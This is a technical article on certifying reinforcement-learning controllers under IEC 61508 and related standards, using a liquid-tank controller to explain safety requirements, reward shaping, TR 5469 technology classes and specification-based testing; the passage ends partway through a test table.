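# Certifying learned controllers under functional-safety standards: specification-based tests, requirement traceability and reward functions

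## What do functional-safety standards ask of a controller, and what changes when it is learned?

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings guards against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs. Both examples come from a short guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) to IEC 61508, its general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts.

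The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998 and the second in 2010. Standards for process plants, machinery, railways and cars build on it. Manufacturers usually obtain certificates from independent companies such as TÜV and Exida, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

The standard covers ordinary controllers as well as emergency systems. Many plants have a separate protection system that steps in when normal control fails, but if the control system itself carries out a safety function (an action needed to reach or keep a safe state), IEC counts it as safety-related and the standard applies in full.

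A controller for a liquid tank illustrates these demands. The tank has a wall 100 cm high. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves at a rate that varies with demand. Once per second, the controller reads the level and sets the inlet valve to open or closed. The production goal is to maximize throughput, the amount of liquid that passes through the tank. Three safety requirements limit how the controller may pursue this goal.

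- **R1.** The level never exceeds 90 cm.
- **R2.** When the level reaches 85 cm, the inlet is closed within 2 seconds.
- **R3.** After switching, the valve keeps its new position for at least 3 seconds.

R3 protects the valve from rapid cycling, which would wear it out. The 5 cm between the two levels gives the valve time to act, because if the level can rise by at most 2.5 cm per second, two more seconds of inflow add no more than 5 cm. Together, R2 and R3 can leave only one moment to close the valve. Suppose the valve opens at second 10 and the level reaches 85 cm at second 11. Under R3 the valve cannot close before second 13, and under R2 it cannot close later, so it must close at exactly second 13.

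### From hazard analysis to independent assessment

IEC 61508 divides the work into a safety lifecycle of 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning. Hazard and risk analysis comes early. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, engineers go through the plant section by section and combine process quantities with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For the tank, "more level" leads to overflow. The team records what could cause the overflow (a valve stuck open, a controller that keeps filling the tank), how often that might happen and how bad the result would be. It then compares the risk with what the owner or the regulator will accept.

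Where the risk is too high, the team defines safety functions. According to Intertek's *Understanding the IEC 61508 Lifecycle* (2026), the team must specify a function for each hazardous event, along with its trigger, action, response time, integrity level and the operating conditions under which it must work. IEC's guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within 1 second, at safety integrity level 2. The 5 mm and 1 second limits come from the hazard analysis. The integrity level comes from the risk assessment, which is based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and how often operators lift the cover.

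A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4, that specify how dependable a safety function must be. Each grade sets a range of permitted failure probabilities and a set of development methods, which are stricter at higher grades. IEC (2022) stresses in an overview of the standard that the grade applies to the function, not to a device or program alone. For the blade, the grade covers everything from the cover switch to the brake.

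Lundteigen shows how a team arrives at a grade, using the example of a pressure tank. Without protection, the tank would over-pressurise about once a year. The owner tolerates this once in 1,000 years, so the protective measures must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve contributes a factor of 10, which leaves 100 for the electronic safety function, and the team assigns SIL 2. In such calculations, the team may count ordinary process control for a factor of 10 at most, because it cannot claim that a system outside the standard is more dependable than the weakest system inside it. A designer who wants a controller to contribute more has to develop it as a safety system.

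The results go into the safety requirements specification, which states what each safety function must do and how reliably. According to the IEC, these requirements "must be fully determined" before the design begins. The entry for R2 would contain the trip point (85 cm), the action (close the inlet), the response time (2 seconds) and the safe state (inlet closed). It would also give the assumed maximum rate of rise (2.5 cm per second), the response to a faulty level sensor, the arrangements for manual shutdown and the behaviour during start-up and maintenance.

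Engineers then follow a process drawn as a V, with design steps going down one side and testing steps going up the other. On the way down, they turn the specification into software requirements, an architecture, a division into modules, a design for each module and finally code. At each step they verify that the output agrees with the input, and they record which requirement each design element serves, a practice called traceability. On the way up, they test the modules individually, then the modules together, then the whole software on its hardware. The last step is validation, in which they test the finished system against the original safety requirements, eventually at the plant itself.

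The last step is the functional safety assessment, a review by people who took no part in the project. Lundteigen describes assessors who interview the staff and spot-check the main documents, typically in a visit of one or two days after a few days of preparation. In the process industry, one such assessment is mandatory before start-up and others follow at intervals during operation. Because an assessor cannot work out how the software works in two days, the argument for safety must already be on paper, in a form that an outsider can follow from hazard to passed test. The 2010 edition sets minimum levels of independence for the assessors. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the same order of phases and has tables of minimum independence levels for verification and validation as well as for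 assessment.

### Random and systematic failure

A safety function can fail because a part wears out, as when a valve sticks or a pressure sensor drifts. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, notes that the failure rate may be predictable. Engineers can therefore use failure rates from the field to calculate how likely the function is to fail when needed, and compare the result with the target for the SIL.

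A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer types 95 where the specification has 85, the tank controller will miss the trip point every time. Only a change to the design removes such a failure, because a second copy of the program on another computer would contain the same mistake.

According to IEC's overview, the British Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced each one to the lifecycle phase where its primary cause arose. Specification accounted for 44 percent, changes after commissioning for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for 15 percent, and installation for 6 percent. These shares are rough, since 44 percent of 34 is only 15 incidents, but they suggest that a controller can be built exactly as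 specified and still be dangerous.

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010) states that the probability of systematic failures, which are caused by mistakes, "cannot in general be quantified". Instead, a developer who has met all the requirements of the standard may claim that the safety function achieves its target. Many of those requirements concern how people work. For software written from scratch, the standard highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every SIL, and automatic analysis of error-prone language constructs at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended measure must explain why.

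So for systematic failure, much of the evidence is about how the system was developed. Testing is still essential, but IEC's guide accepts that it is impossible in practice "to test all possible behaviour" of a complex system, and the prescribed methods make up for the tests that can't be run.

Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. According to Lundteigen, engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that replaced them because software was less transparent, its faults could stay hidden until rare conditions triggered them, and there was no accepted way to develop it safely. Its logic was also easier to modify, so an update could accidentally introduce new faults. Several of these objections apply fairly well to neural networks. Engineers answered them for software by agreeing on ways to write and check it, on the assumption that somebody writes the logic.

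### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each step, the learner, called the agent, receives the state, which describes the environment's current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. For the tank, the state consists of the level, the valve position and the seconds since the last switch. The actions are "open" and "closed", and the simplest reward is the amount of liquid that passes through the tank each second.

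A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes policies that use only the current state from policies that also use earlier ones. This matters for R3 because the actions of a policy without memory can't depend on how long ago the valve moved unless the state includes a timer, so the tank's state has one.

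The agent does not try to maximise the reward of the next second alone. It maximises the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 seconds away counts for about 37 percent of its value. Demand on the tank varies randomly, so the same policy produces a different return on each run. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

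In most modern applications the policy is a neural network, a long formula whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from arbitrary parameters. The network controls the tank for a while, then an algorithm identifies which actions led to higher returns and adjusts the parameters so that the network takes such actions more often. This cycle repeats many times. Training on a real tank would be slow and cause frequent overflows, so developers usually train in a simulator. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the simulator must reproduce the real dynamics accurately and cover the conditions the controller will meet.

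Throughput alone would teach the policy nothing about R1 to R3. The usual remedy is to add reward terms, for example a penalty for every second above 90 cm, another for a late closure and a third for switching too soon:

reward = throughput − w₁ · (R1 penalty) − w₂ · (R2 penalty) − w₃ · (R3 penalty)

The engineer picks the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ by judgement and experiment. A policy trained on a hand-written reward with these added bonuses or penalties is called a reward-shaped policy.

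When training ends, developers can freeze the parameters so that the network in the plant is the one they tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that a model which keeps learning drifts from the behaviour its developers tested. A frozen network that always picks its highest-scoring action gives the same output for the same input. If it leaves the inlet open at 86 cm in some state, it will do so each time that state returns, which makes the fault a systematic failure in the sense of the standard.

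### The same requirements in a program and in a network

A conventional program for the tank needs only a few lines:

```
every second:
    read the level
    if the valve is open and the level is 85 or more:    request "close"
    if the valve is closed and the level is 70 or less:  request "open"
    if the last switch was less than 3 seconds ago:      drop the request
    carry out the request
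```

A reviewer can trace each requirement to the code. The line with the 85 implements R2, and the line that drops requests implements R3. R1 follows from the R2 line and two recorded assumptions, that the level rises by at most 2.5 cm per second and that the valve takes no more than a second to close. The program may detect the crossing up to a second late and the valve may need another second, so the level can rise by up to 5 cm before the valve closes. The reviewer can also check that R3 never delays a closure, because the inlet opens only at 70 cm or below and the level then needs at least 6 seconds to reach 85 cm. If the safety team later lowers the trip point to 84 cm, a programmer changes one number and repeats the tests that depend on it.

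A small network for the same task might have the three state values as inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each and two outputs, one score for "open" and one for "closed". It would have 4,546 parameters. None of them is the trip point, and no group of them is the 3-second timer rule. The network may close the inlet at 85 cm on every run, but it does so as the combined result of thousands of multiplications and additions. To move the trip point to 84 cm, the developers would change the reward and train again, which could alter every parameter and therefore the behaviour under R1 and R3. The code that carries out the multiplications is ordinary software that reviewers can inspect line by line, but it would be the same for a policy that floods the tank.

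Lundteigen locates the difficulty in the specification, which for a trained system exists only implicitly in the training data. For the tank policy, those data come from the simulator and the reward. The Bureau of Indian Standards likewise calls functions that contain machine learning "less specification-driven" than conventional ones. The safety requirements still apply, however. Imrie and colleagues studied a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. They could apply the vehicle's requirements to the learned component unchanged, because the component controlled everything the vehicle did, but they could not break them down into rules for single decisions. Whether an action in a given state is safe depends on what follows, and the developers had turned to learning because they did not know that relationship.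 R1 to R3 cannot be broken down this way either. They describe the behaviour of the whole controller over time, and the controller has no smaller modules to design or test.

The network also mixes purposes that should be kept separate under the standard. When one system carries out several safety functions of different grades, IEC requires the entire system to meet the highest grade unless the functions are sufficiently independent. Assessors also ask whether the software separates safety functions from everything else. The trained policy uses the same parameters for R1, R2, R3 and throughput, so the whole network, including its production function, would have to meet the highest grade.

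Anyone certifying the tank controller therefore faces three questions. How much can specification-based evidence establish when the test cases and pass criteria come from R1 to R3 and nobody inspects the network's internals? Can a policy trained with a shaped reward supply that evidence to the standard required for a SIL? Where does the trace from hazard to passed test break once an engineer has written a safety requirement as a reward term?

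## Do the standards allow a learned controller in a safety function?

IEC 61508 has no general ban on learned controllers, but its current edition, from 2010, offers no recognised way to show that one complies. A third edition is close to publication. Its draft covers some learned software if the developer also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440, an unfinished companion specification on AI. For now, a team that wants to rely on the tank policy for R1 to R3 has to build its own case and persuade an assessor to accept it.

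### The 2010 edition

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, rates design techniques for each SIL, from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". Its table on software architecture has one AI entry, "artificial intelligence – fault correction". This entry has no recommendation for or against at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, presents these ratings as the key guidance on AI of every kind.

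That interpretation reads the entry broadly. The entry concerns fault correction, in which software diagnoses a fault in the running system and works around it, whereas the tank policy only opens and closes a valve. A technique marked "not recommended" is also still allowed, provided the developer gives the reasons for using it during safety planning and agrees them with the assessor. Even on the broad reading, a team could use the tank policy at SIL 1 without specially justifying the choice of AI, and could argue for it at SIL 2.

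The rest of Part 3 is the harder obstacle because it contains no exemption for trained networks. An assessor would expect the same module designs and code reviews as for a conventional program, but the tank policy has no design for R2 that the assessor could review. In 2022, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, wrote *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* for KAN, the German commission on safety standardisation. They concluded that the standard holds "no usable information" on the subject.

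Some other international standards explicitly forbid AI, according to the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which does not name them. Developers therefore have to check their industry's standard as well as IEC 61508.

A learned controller could also take a role outside the standard, which, according to IEC, does not cover a system that can achieve a tolerable risk on its own while needing less integrity than SIL 1. Ordinary process control usually has such a role. The same limit of a factor of 10 in the risk calculation would apply to the learned controller.

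### Technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 is the first attempt by the committees behind IEC 61508 and their AI counterparts to decide which AI is suitable for a safety function. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a product cannot be certified against it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions.

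TR 5469 deals with protective devices. Functional-safety engineers first try to design a hazard out, then add protective devices, and then inform users about the remaining risk. For the tank, these steps might be a higher wall, an automatic closure at 85 cm and a warning sign. TR 5469 provides no method for using AI in the first or last step.

One of the scheme's two axes is the technology class, which depends on how far developers can demonstrate the properties that a safety function needs.

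- **Class I.** Developers can build and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II.** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III.** Existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

Each technology element in a product has its own class, so the product as a whole does not have a single one. For machine learning, the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists elements that include the model, the framework that trains it, compilers, libraries, the machine code and the processor. The C++ libraries that execute a neural network are class I, since reviewers can check them like any other software. A deep learning model is more likely to be class II or class III. In the tank controller, the multiplication routine is class I,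 and the 4,546 trained parameters are the element in dispute.

When an engineer sets the parameters of a simple linear formula by hand, the parameters reflect the engineer's knowledge, and the ordinary lifecycle applies. TR 5469 also allows class I treatment for learned parameters when engineers can analyse them after training, extract the relationship they encode and add it to general engineering knowledge. This is difficult for complex networks, because their parameters may not correspond to anything a human would recognise as reasoning.

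The tank policy could be class I or class II. Suppose the sensor reports the level in steps of 0.1 cm and the timer input stops counting at 3 seconds. With 1,001 levels, two valve positions and four timer values, the network can receive only 8,008 different inputs, so engineers could list its decision for each one. If the list reduced to a simple rule, such as "close at 84.2 cm once the timer allows it", they could validate the rule and write it as ordinary code. That code would be a class I element, but it would replace the network. If the list showed an irregular boundary that nobody could explain, the team would have to argue for class II. A controller that takes camera images has far too many possible inputs to list.

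### Usage levels and the tank policy

The other axis is the usage level, which describes what the AI does and how close it comes to the safety function. The same tank policy would receive different levels depending on its role.

- **Level A1** is for AI that operates within a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions about its function. The tank policy belongs here if it controls the inlet alone and nothing else enforces R1 to R3.
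- **Level A2** is for AI within such a system that cannot make those decisions. A network that watches the level sensor for signs of drift and alerts a technician would be an example.
- **Level B1** is for AI that engineers use only during development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions. An example is a tool that learns a switching rule in the simulator and turns it into ordinary controller code.
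- **Level B2** is for development tools where automated decision-making is not possible. A network might search for demand patterns that make a conventional tank program fail, and hand them to engineers as test cases.
- **Level C** is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. The tank policy has this level if it runs normal production while a separate conventional system closes the inlet at 85 cm.
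- **Level D** is for AI outside the safety function that cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour. A network that forecasts tomorrow's demand on an isolated computer would qualify.

Having an operator confirm every valve action, so that the network no longer decides anything, is not an easy way out of level A1. R2 leaves 2 seconds for the closure, which is very little time for a person to notice a request, judge it and respond. TR 5469 also cautions that human oversight can add risk. Its example is a driver who does not notice black ice, does not understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

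The Bureau of Indian Standards text combines class and usage level in one table, which can be condensed as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements for the usage level | No suitable properties and methods known in 2024 | No |
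| D | Risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Same as class I | Same as class I | Possible |

The tank policy is the sole controller, so it is at level A1. TR 5469 describes a way to use it in a safety function only if its developers can show that additional methods achieve the required properties, which would make it class II. Otherwise it is class III.

A separate protection system does not remove this condition. At level C, a class III network still has no accepted route, even though it performs no safety function, because it can affect safety indirectly. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the separate system fails to close the inlet once in 100 demands. If the policy lets the level reach 85 cm once a year, a failed closure occurs about once in 100 years. If the policy does so ten times a year, a failed closure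 occurs about once in 10 years, even though the protection system is no less reliable. Developers who want level C therefore have to establish how often the policy will trigger the protection system. Whether a stronger barrier could bring the policy down to level D depends on the design of the separate component, which a later section covers.

At every level except D, the rule on learning forbids the installed policy from adjusting its own parameters. Developers may train the tank policy in a simulator, freeze it, test it and install it. They may also train a new version offline on data from the plant, but they must then test and install it as a modification. Changes to the installed policy's parameters matter less at level D, because the learning system cannot affect the safety function.

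### From a class to acceptance criteria

TR 5469 provides a procedure for deriving the "additional requirements" in the class II column, rather than a list of them. The procedure divides an AI system into three stages, which are data acquisition, the induction of knowledge from the data and human expertise, and the processing of new inputs into outputs. At each stage the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks them into topics, selects methods for each topic and sets acceptance criteria, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty.

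For the tank, the data come from the simulator. A desirable property would be that the simulated tank behaves like the real one, and a criterion for this could be that the simulation includes level rises of up to 2.5 cm per second. For the training stage, the team might require that training from different random starting parameters produces policies that behave similarly near 85 cm. For the processing stage, it might require that the frozen policy still meets R2 when the level reading is off by half a centimetre.

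The developer then places these criteria in an overall argument, such as an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. The argument has to fit an accepted principle for judging risk, such as that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or that a new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text reviews the literature on several sources of risk to help developers choose properties, including the degree of automation, the transparency of decisions, the complexity of the environment, malicious inputs, problems with AI hardware and the maturity of the technology. But the developer still chooses the properties case by case. The table also has no column for the SIL, so SIL 1 and SIL 3 functions with the same class and usage level fall in the same cell. Any difference in how they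 are treated has to come from the existing standards and from what the assessor accepts.

Steimers and Bömer criticised the scheme while it was still a draft. They argued that the usage levels ignore the risk from the whole system. The policy would be at level A1 whether the tank held water or acid. They also objected that the class depends only on compliance with present or future functional-safety standards and not on any feature of the technology, even though the report was written because those standards don't cover AI. They would have preferred classes based on the specific properties of AI systems that the report discusses in a later chapter.

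The published version only partly answers this objection. A note calls those properties highly relevant to the classification, but the definitions of the classes still refer to standards and available methods. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether the tank policy is class II or class III, and no measurement would settle it. However, if someone develops a convincing method for verifying a type of network, these definitions allow that type to move from class III to class II without a revision of the scheme.

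### The third edition of IEC 61508

When Steimers and Bömer wrote in 2022, the planned revision of IEC 61508 made no provision for AI. That had changed by February 2025, when IEC circulated a draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, with new entries for "software technology classes". Under the draft scope in Part 1, the standard applies to class I algorithms and, in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II algorithms. The scope does not list class III, which leaves those algorithms without a route to compliance.

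The draft of Part 3 that IEC published for comment is less clear. Its scope applies the standard to class I, then mentions classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb. Read literally, the sentence might bring class III software into the standard, which would contradict Part 1, but some words are probably missing. A developer should check the final text.

Under the 2010 edition, the team behind the tank policy has to start by explaining to an assessor why the policy is acceptable when the standard does not address trained controllers. Under the new edition, the team could start by claiming class II, which it would have to justify, then show compliance with both documents and argue about the evidence.

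However, the new edition does not add a set of techniques for trained networks. In its list of changes to Part 1, IEC describes the AI change as a clarification of scope, with references to external guidance. In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), Anton Alexeev, a functional-safety specialist at a Finnish consultancy, notes that the edition makes some provision for "non-deterministic algorithms" but goes into little detail, and he doubts that the methods are mature. The frozen tank policy is deterministic, but his doubt applies to it too.

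Several general changes to the software requirements would also affect a learned controller. IEC lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. Because retraining can alter every parameter, developers who retrain the tank policy have little basis for skipping any earlier test.

Traceability requirements move from the individual lifecycle phases into one table of activities that span the software lifecycle. IEC has also clarified the corresponding rules for complete systems in Part 2. Neither change exempts developers of learned software from recording which part of the design implements which requirement.

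A new annex covers offline support tools, the programs that engineers use during development. The draft scope of Part 3 includes software used to develop a safety-related system, which seems to cover the tank simulator and the training program. An error in the simulated outflow could train the policy to close too late, just as a faulty compiler could corrupt a correct program. On this reading, the team would have to justify its trust in the simulator as well as in the controller.

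None of this is in force yet. National committees had until 13 November 2026 to cast their final votes on Parts 1, 2 and 3, and IEC set the same date for Part 5, which explains how to determine a SIL. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date in *Standards Development*. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the published standard, and a certificate "to the third edition" would refer to a draft.

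### TS 22440

TS 22440 is meant to turn the material of TR 5469 into requirements. The proposal for it, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, argued that existing functional-safety standards do not fully cover AI and that this makes it hard for industry to adopt the technology. The drafters, like those of TR 5469, come from AI and functional safety. According to BSI, the joint group has one committee for each field.

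Part 1 of TS 22440 contains the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, they cover properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, and developers should use the document together with the applicable functional-safety standards. TS 22440 supplements those standards, so a team could not certify the tank policy under it alone and skip the hazard analysis or the safety requirements specification. The scope is largely that of TR 5469, but its coverage of AI-assisted development extends to verification, so it would also apply to the network that searches for failures in a conventional tank program.

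Part 3 gives worked examples. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a project whose comment period closed on 10 April 2026. The DIN entry also lists Part 1 as a project. Teams can use the drafts to prepare, but assessors can't enforce them as published requirements.

The timing matters because the third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II algorithms. If the third edition comes out first, its scope will cover algorithms such as the tank policy while some of the requirements for them remain unpublished.

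### Machinery, road vehicles and aviation

The tank is part of a process plant. Other industries have different rules for learned controllers, and in some cases there is a legal requirement as well as the technical standards.

Machinery manufacturers use IEC 62061 or ISO 13849 to design safety functions. IEC (2021) aligned the definitions in IEC 62061 with those of IEC 61508 and extended the standard to non-electrical technologies, but did not create a route for machine learning. The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so manufacturers cannot simply declare that these components comply. Whether a policy frozen before delivery counts as "self-evolving" is debatable, because its behaviour evolved in the factory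 but stays fixed at the customer's site, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for the independent assessment.

The car industry has more detailed guidance. Its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but does not perform well enough for the situation. Learned functions often fail this way. For example, a network may run as its developers built it and still miss a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO 21448 has an annex on the implications for machine learning.

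ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both standards and covers AI in road vehicles. It has a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems (ISO, 2024), and its drafters took ideas from TR 5469. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to publish guidance before there is full agreement on a standard. ISO is also revising ISO 26262. It closed the comment period on a working draft of the first part in March 2026, so a new edition is probably some way off. Someone developing a learned controller for a tank-like function in a car, such as battery cooling, now has a published document to follow, unlike a developer in the process industry.

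Aviation has gone furthest in describing how to develop a trained model, but its main guidance initially left out reinforcement learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for planned activities that show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. It extends conventional software assurance to managing the training data, training the model and verifying the result. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning for later. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE planned to limit the first issue of ARP6983, their joint process standard for AI in aircraft, to offline supervised learning.

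TR 5469 does not distinguish supervised learning from reinforcement learning, so an image classifier and a tank policy can fall into the same class. The aviation authorities have some reason to make the distinction. With supervised learning, engineers can inspect a set of examples and check whether each label is correct. With the tank policy, they can inspect only simulated runs and the reward, because there are no labels.

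### What a certificate covers

Certifiers such as TÜV often assess components that other manufacturers then build into their systems. Because a SIL applies to a whole safety function, a component cannot have one by itself. According to a note in the draft of Part 1, a developer can apply the standard to part of a safety function but cannot derive a final SIL statement for that part. Components are instead graded on systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, which measures how well the development process guards against systematic failures at the corresponding SIL. The new edition distinguishes SIL from systematic capability more clearly.

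For an AI product, a buyer also has to check which technology element the certifier examined, since it may be the processor. IEC states in another note to the draft that the concept of a SIL can apply to hardware that runs class I, class II or class III algorithms. A processor can therefore earn a high grade whatever network it runs. In 2020, for example, TÜV SÜD assessed Xavier, a chip that NVIDIA sells for automated driving, under ISO 26262. The result does not apply to the networks that a car maker loads onto the chip.

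A certificate may instead cover the software used to run the network, such as a compiler or a library of mathematical routines. These are class I elements, and certifiers have decades of experience with similar programs. This certificate supports the claim that the computer correctly calculates the network's output from its parameters and inputs.

Only an assessment of the trained model in its intended use would address R1 to R3. The certificate would have to identify the exact parameter version, the safety function, and the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the maximum rise of 2.5 cm per second. It would not cover a retrained version until someone assessed that version. If the processor and library were certified but nobody had assessed the policy, a tank controller could calculate every output without error and still leave the inlet open at 90 cm.

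## How are tests derived from a safety specification when the controller is a neural network?

Testers can derive cases for the tank policy from R1 to R3 much as they would for a conventional program, because specification-based testing needs only the requirements and a controller that runs. It is harder to judge from the passed tests how the policy will behave in untested situations. The structure of the code helps with that judgement for conventional software, but helps very little for a network.

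### The black-box techniques of IEC 61508-3

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists five techniques for functional and black-box testing. For the tank they would work as follows.

- Equivalence classes and boundary values: testers sort the inputs into classes that the controller should treat alike, such as all levels below 85 cm. They try a few members of each class and add cases on either side of every border.
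- Cause-consequence diagrams: engineers start from an event, here the level reaching 85 cm, and follow a chain of questions. Does the sensor report the level? Does the controller request closure? Does the valve move? Every path through the diagram becomes a test.
- Model-based test generation: a program walks through a small model of the required behaviour and writes a test for each step. A model for R3 needs only four states, since the valve is open or closed and either free to switch or not.
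- Process simulation: testers connect the controller to a simulated tank and watch the level over time.
- Prototyping or animation: engineers run an early version, or the specification itself, in front of the operators to find out whether the requirements describe what the plant needs.

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the software tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes all five techniques as "applicable to AI technology elements as well". It says the same of error guessing, in which testers try cases they know from experience to be risky. According to the annex, structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed, applies to the libraries and to the code that describes the model, but is less expressive there than in traditional code. The annex describes static analysis, the examination of a program without running it, as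 suitable for the libraries but harder to apply to the model.

The annex is informative rather than normative, and its verdicts are mostly one line long and sometimes inconsistent. It rates boundary value analysis as applicable without reservation for generating tests, but gives it the guarded verdict where the standard lists it again as static analysis. A developer can cite the annex to justify choosing a technique, but not to show that the tests were sufficient.

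### Why covering the code reveals little about behaviour

To execute every branch of the conventional tank program, testers need a case with the valve open at 85 cm or more and another in which the last switch was less than 3 seconds ago. The code follows the requirements, so tests that cover the code tend to cover the requirements too. TR 5469 attributes the efficiency of conventional testing to this match between the structure of the problem and the structure of the software, which most data-driven AI lacks.

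The code that calculates the network's output is a loop that multiplies, adds and, in a common design, replaces negative results with zero. A single input, such as an empty tank with the valve closed, runs every line of it. That input probably also exercises both branches of the comparison with zero, since some of the 128 hidden units are negative and others positive. One test therefore achieves close to full code coverage, whether or not the policy is safe.

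Researchers have tried to apply the idea of coverage to the network itself. In 2017 the developers of the DeepXplore tool introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, and many variants followed. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) separates these structural measures from surprise adequacy, which compares the network's behaviour on a test input with its behaviour on the training data.

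The evidence does not support giving structural measures the role that branch coverage has in ordinary software. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that NLC, a leading criterion, violates two basic principles, namely that coverage should never fall when testers add a test and that it should not depend on the order of the tests. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a small experiment with two agents on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, as showing that high neuron coverage does not go with high reward. The experiment measured reward rather than safety, so it is only indirect evidence, but it gives an assessor no reason to accept a coverage figure as a sign that testing is complete.

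Coverage may still help testers decide which inputs to try next. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool for testing systems with neural controllers. It keeps test inputs that raise coverage, then searches around the promising ones for a violation.

### Single-input tests for the tank policy

The policy receives three inputs, and R1 to R3 set the boundaries between classes of input values. The level is below 85 cm, from 85 to 90 cm, or above 90 cm. The valve is open or closed. The timer shows less than 3 seconds since the last switch, or it has stopped at 3. Combining these gives 12 classes. The policy cannot sense how fast the level is rising, so inflow can be divided into classes only in tests on whole runs.

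Next, the testers work out the correct request in each class. At 85 cm or more, with the valve open and the timer at 3, the policy must request closure at once, because the delays in reading the level and moving the valve can use up the 2 seconds that R2 allows. While the timer is below 3, R3 requires the policy to leave the valve as it is.

When the valve is closed, R2 and R3 together imply an unwritten rule that the policy must not open it above 80 cm. If the policy opens the valve, R3 blocks a closing request for 3 seconds, and the valve may take another second to close. R2 then holds only if the level takes at least 2 seconds to reach 85 cm, and at 2.5 cm per second the level rises 5 cm in that time. If the valve moved instantly, the limit would be 82.5 cm. The conventional program reopens the valve at 70 cm, well below the 80 cm limit, but training a policy to maximize throughput can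 favor reopening it closer to the limit.

| Level (cm) | Valve | Seconds since switch | Correct request | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.9 | open | 3 | either | no requirement applies yet |
| 85.0 | open | 3 | close | R2 |
| 85.1 | open | 3 | close | R2 |
| 85.0 | open | 2 | stay open | R3 |
| 80.1 | closed | 3 | stay closed | R2 and R3 together |
| 60.0 | closed | 2 | stay closed | R3 |

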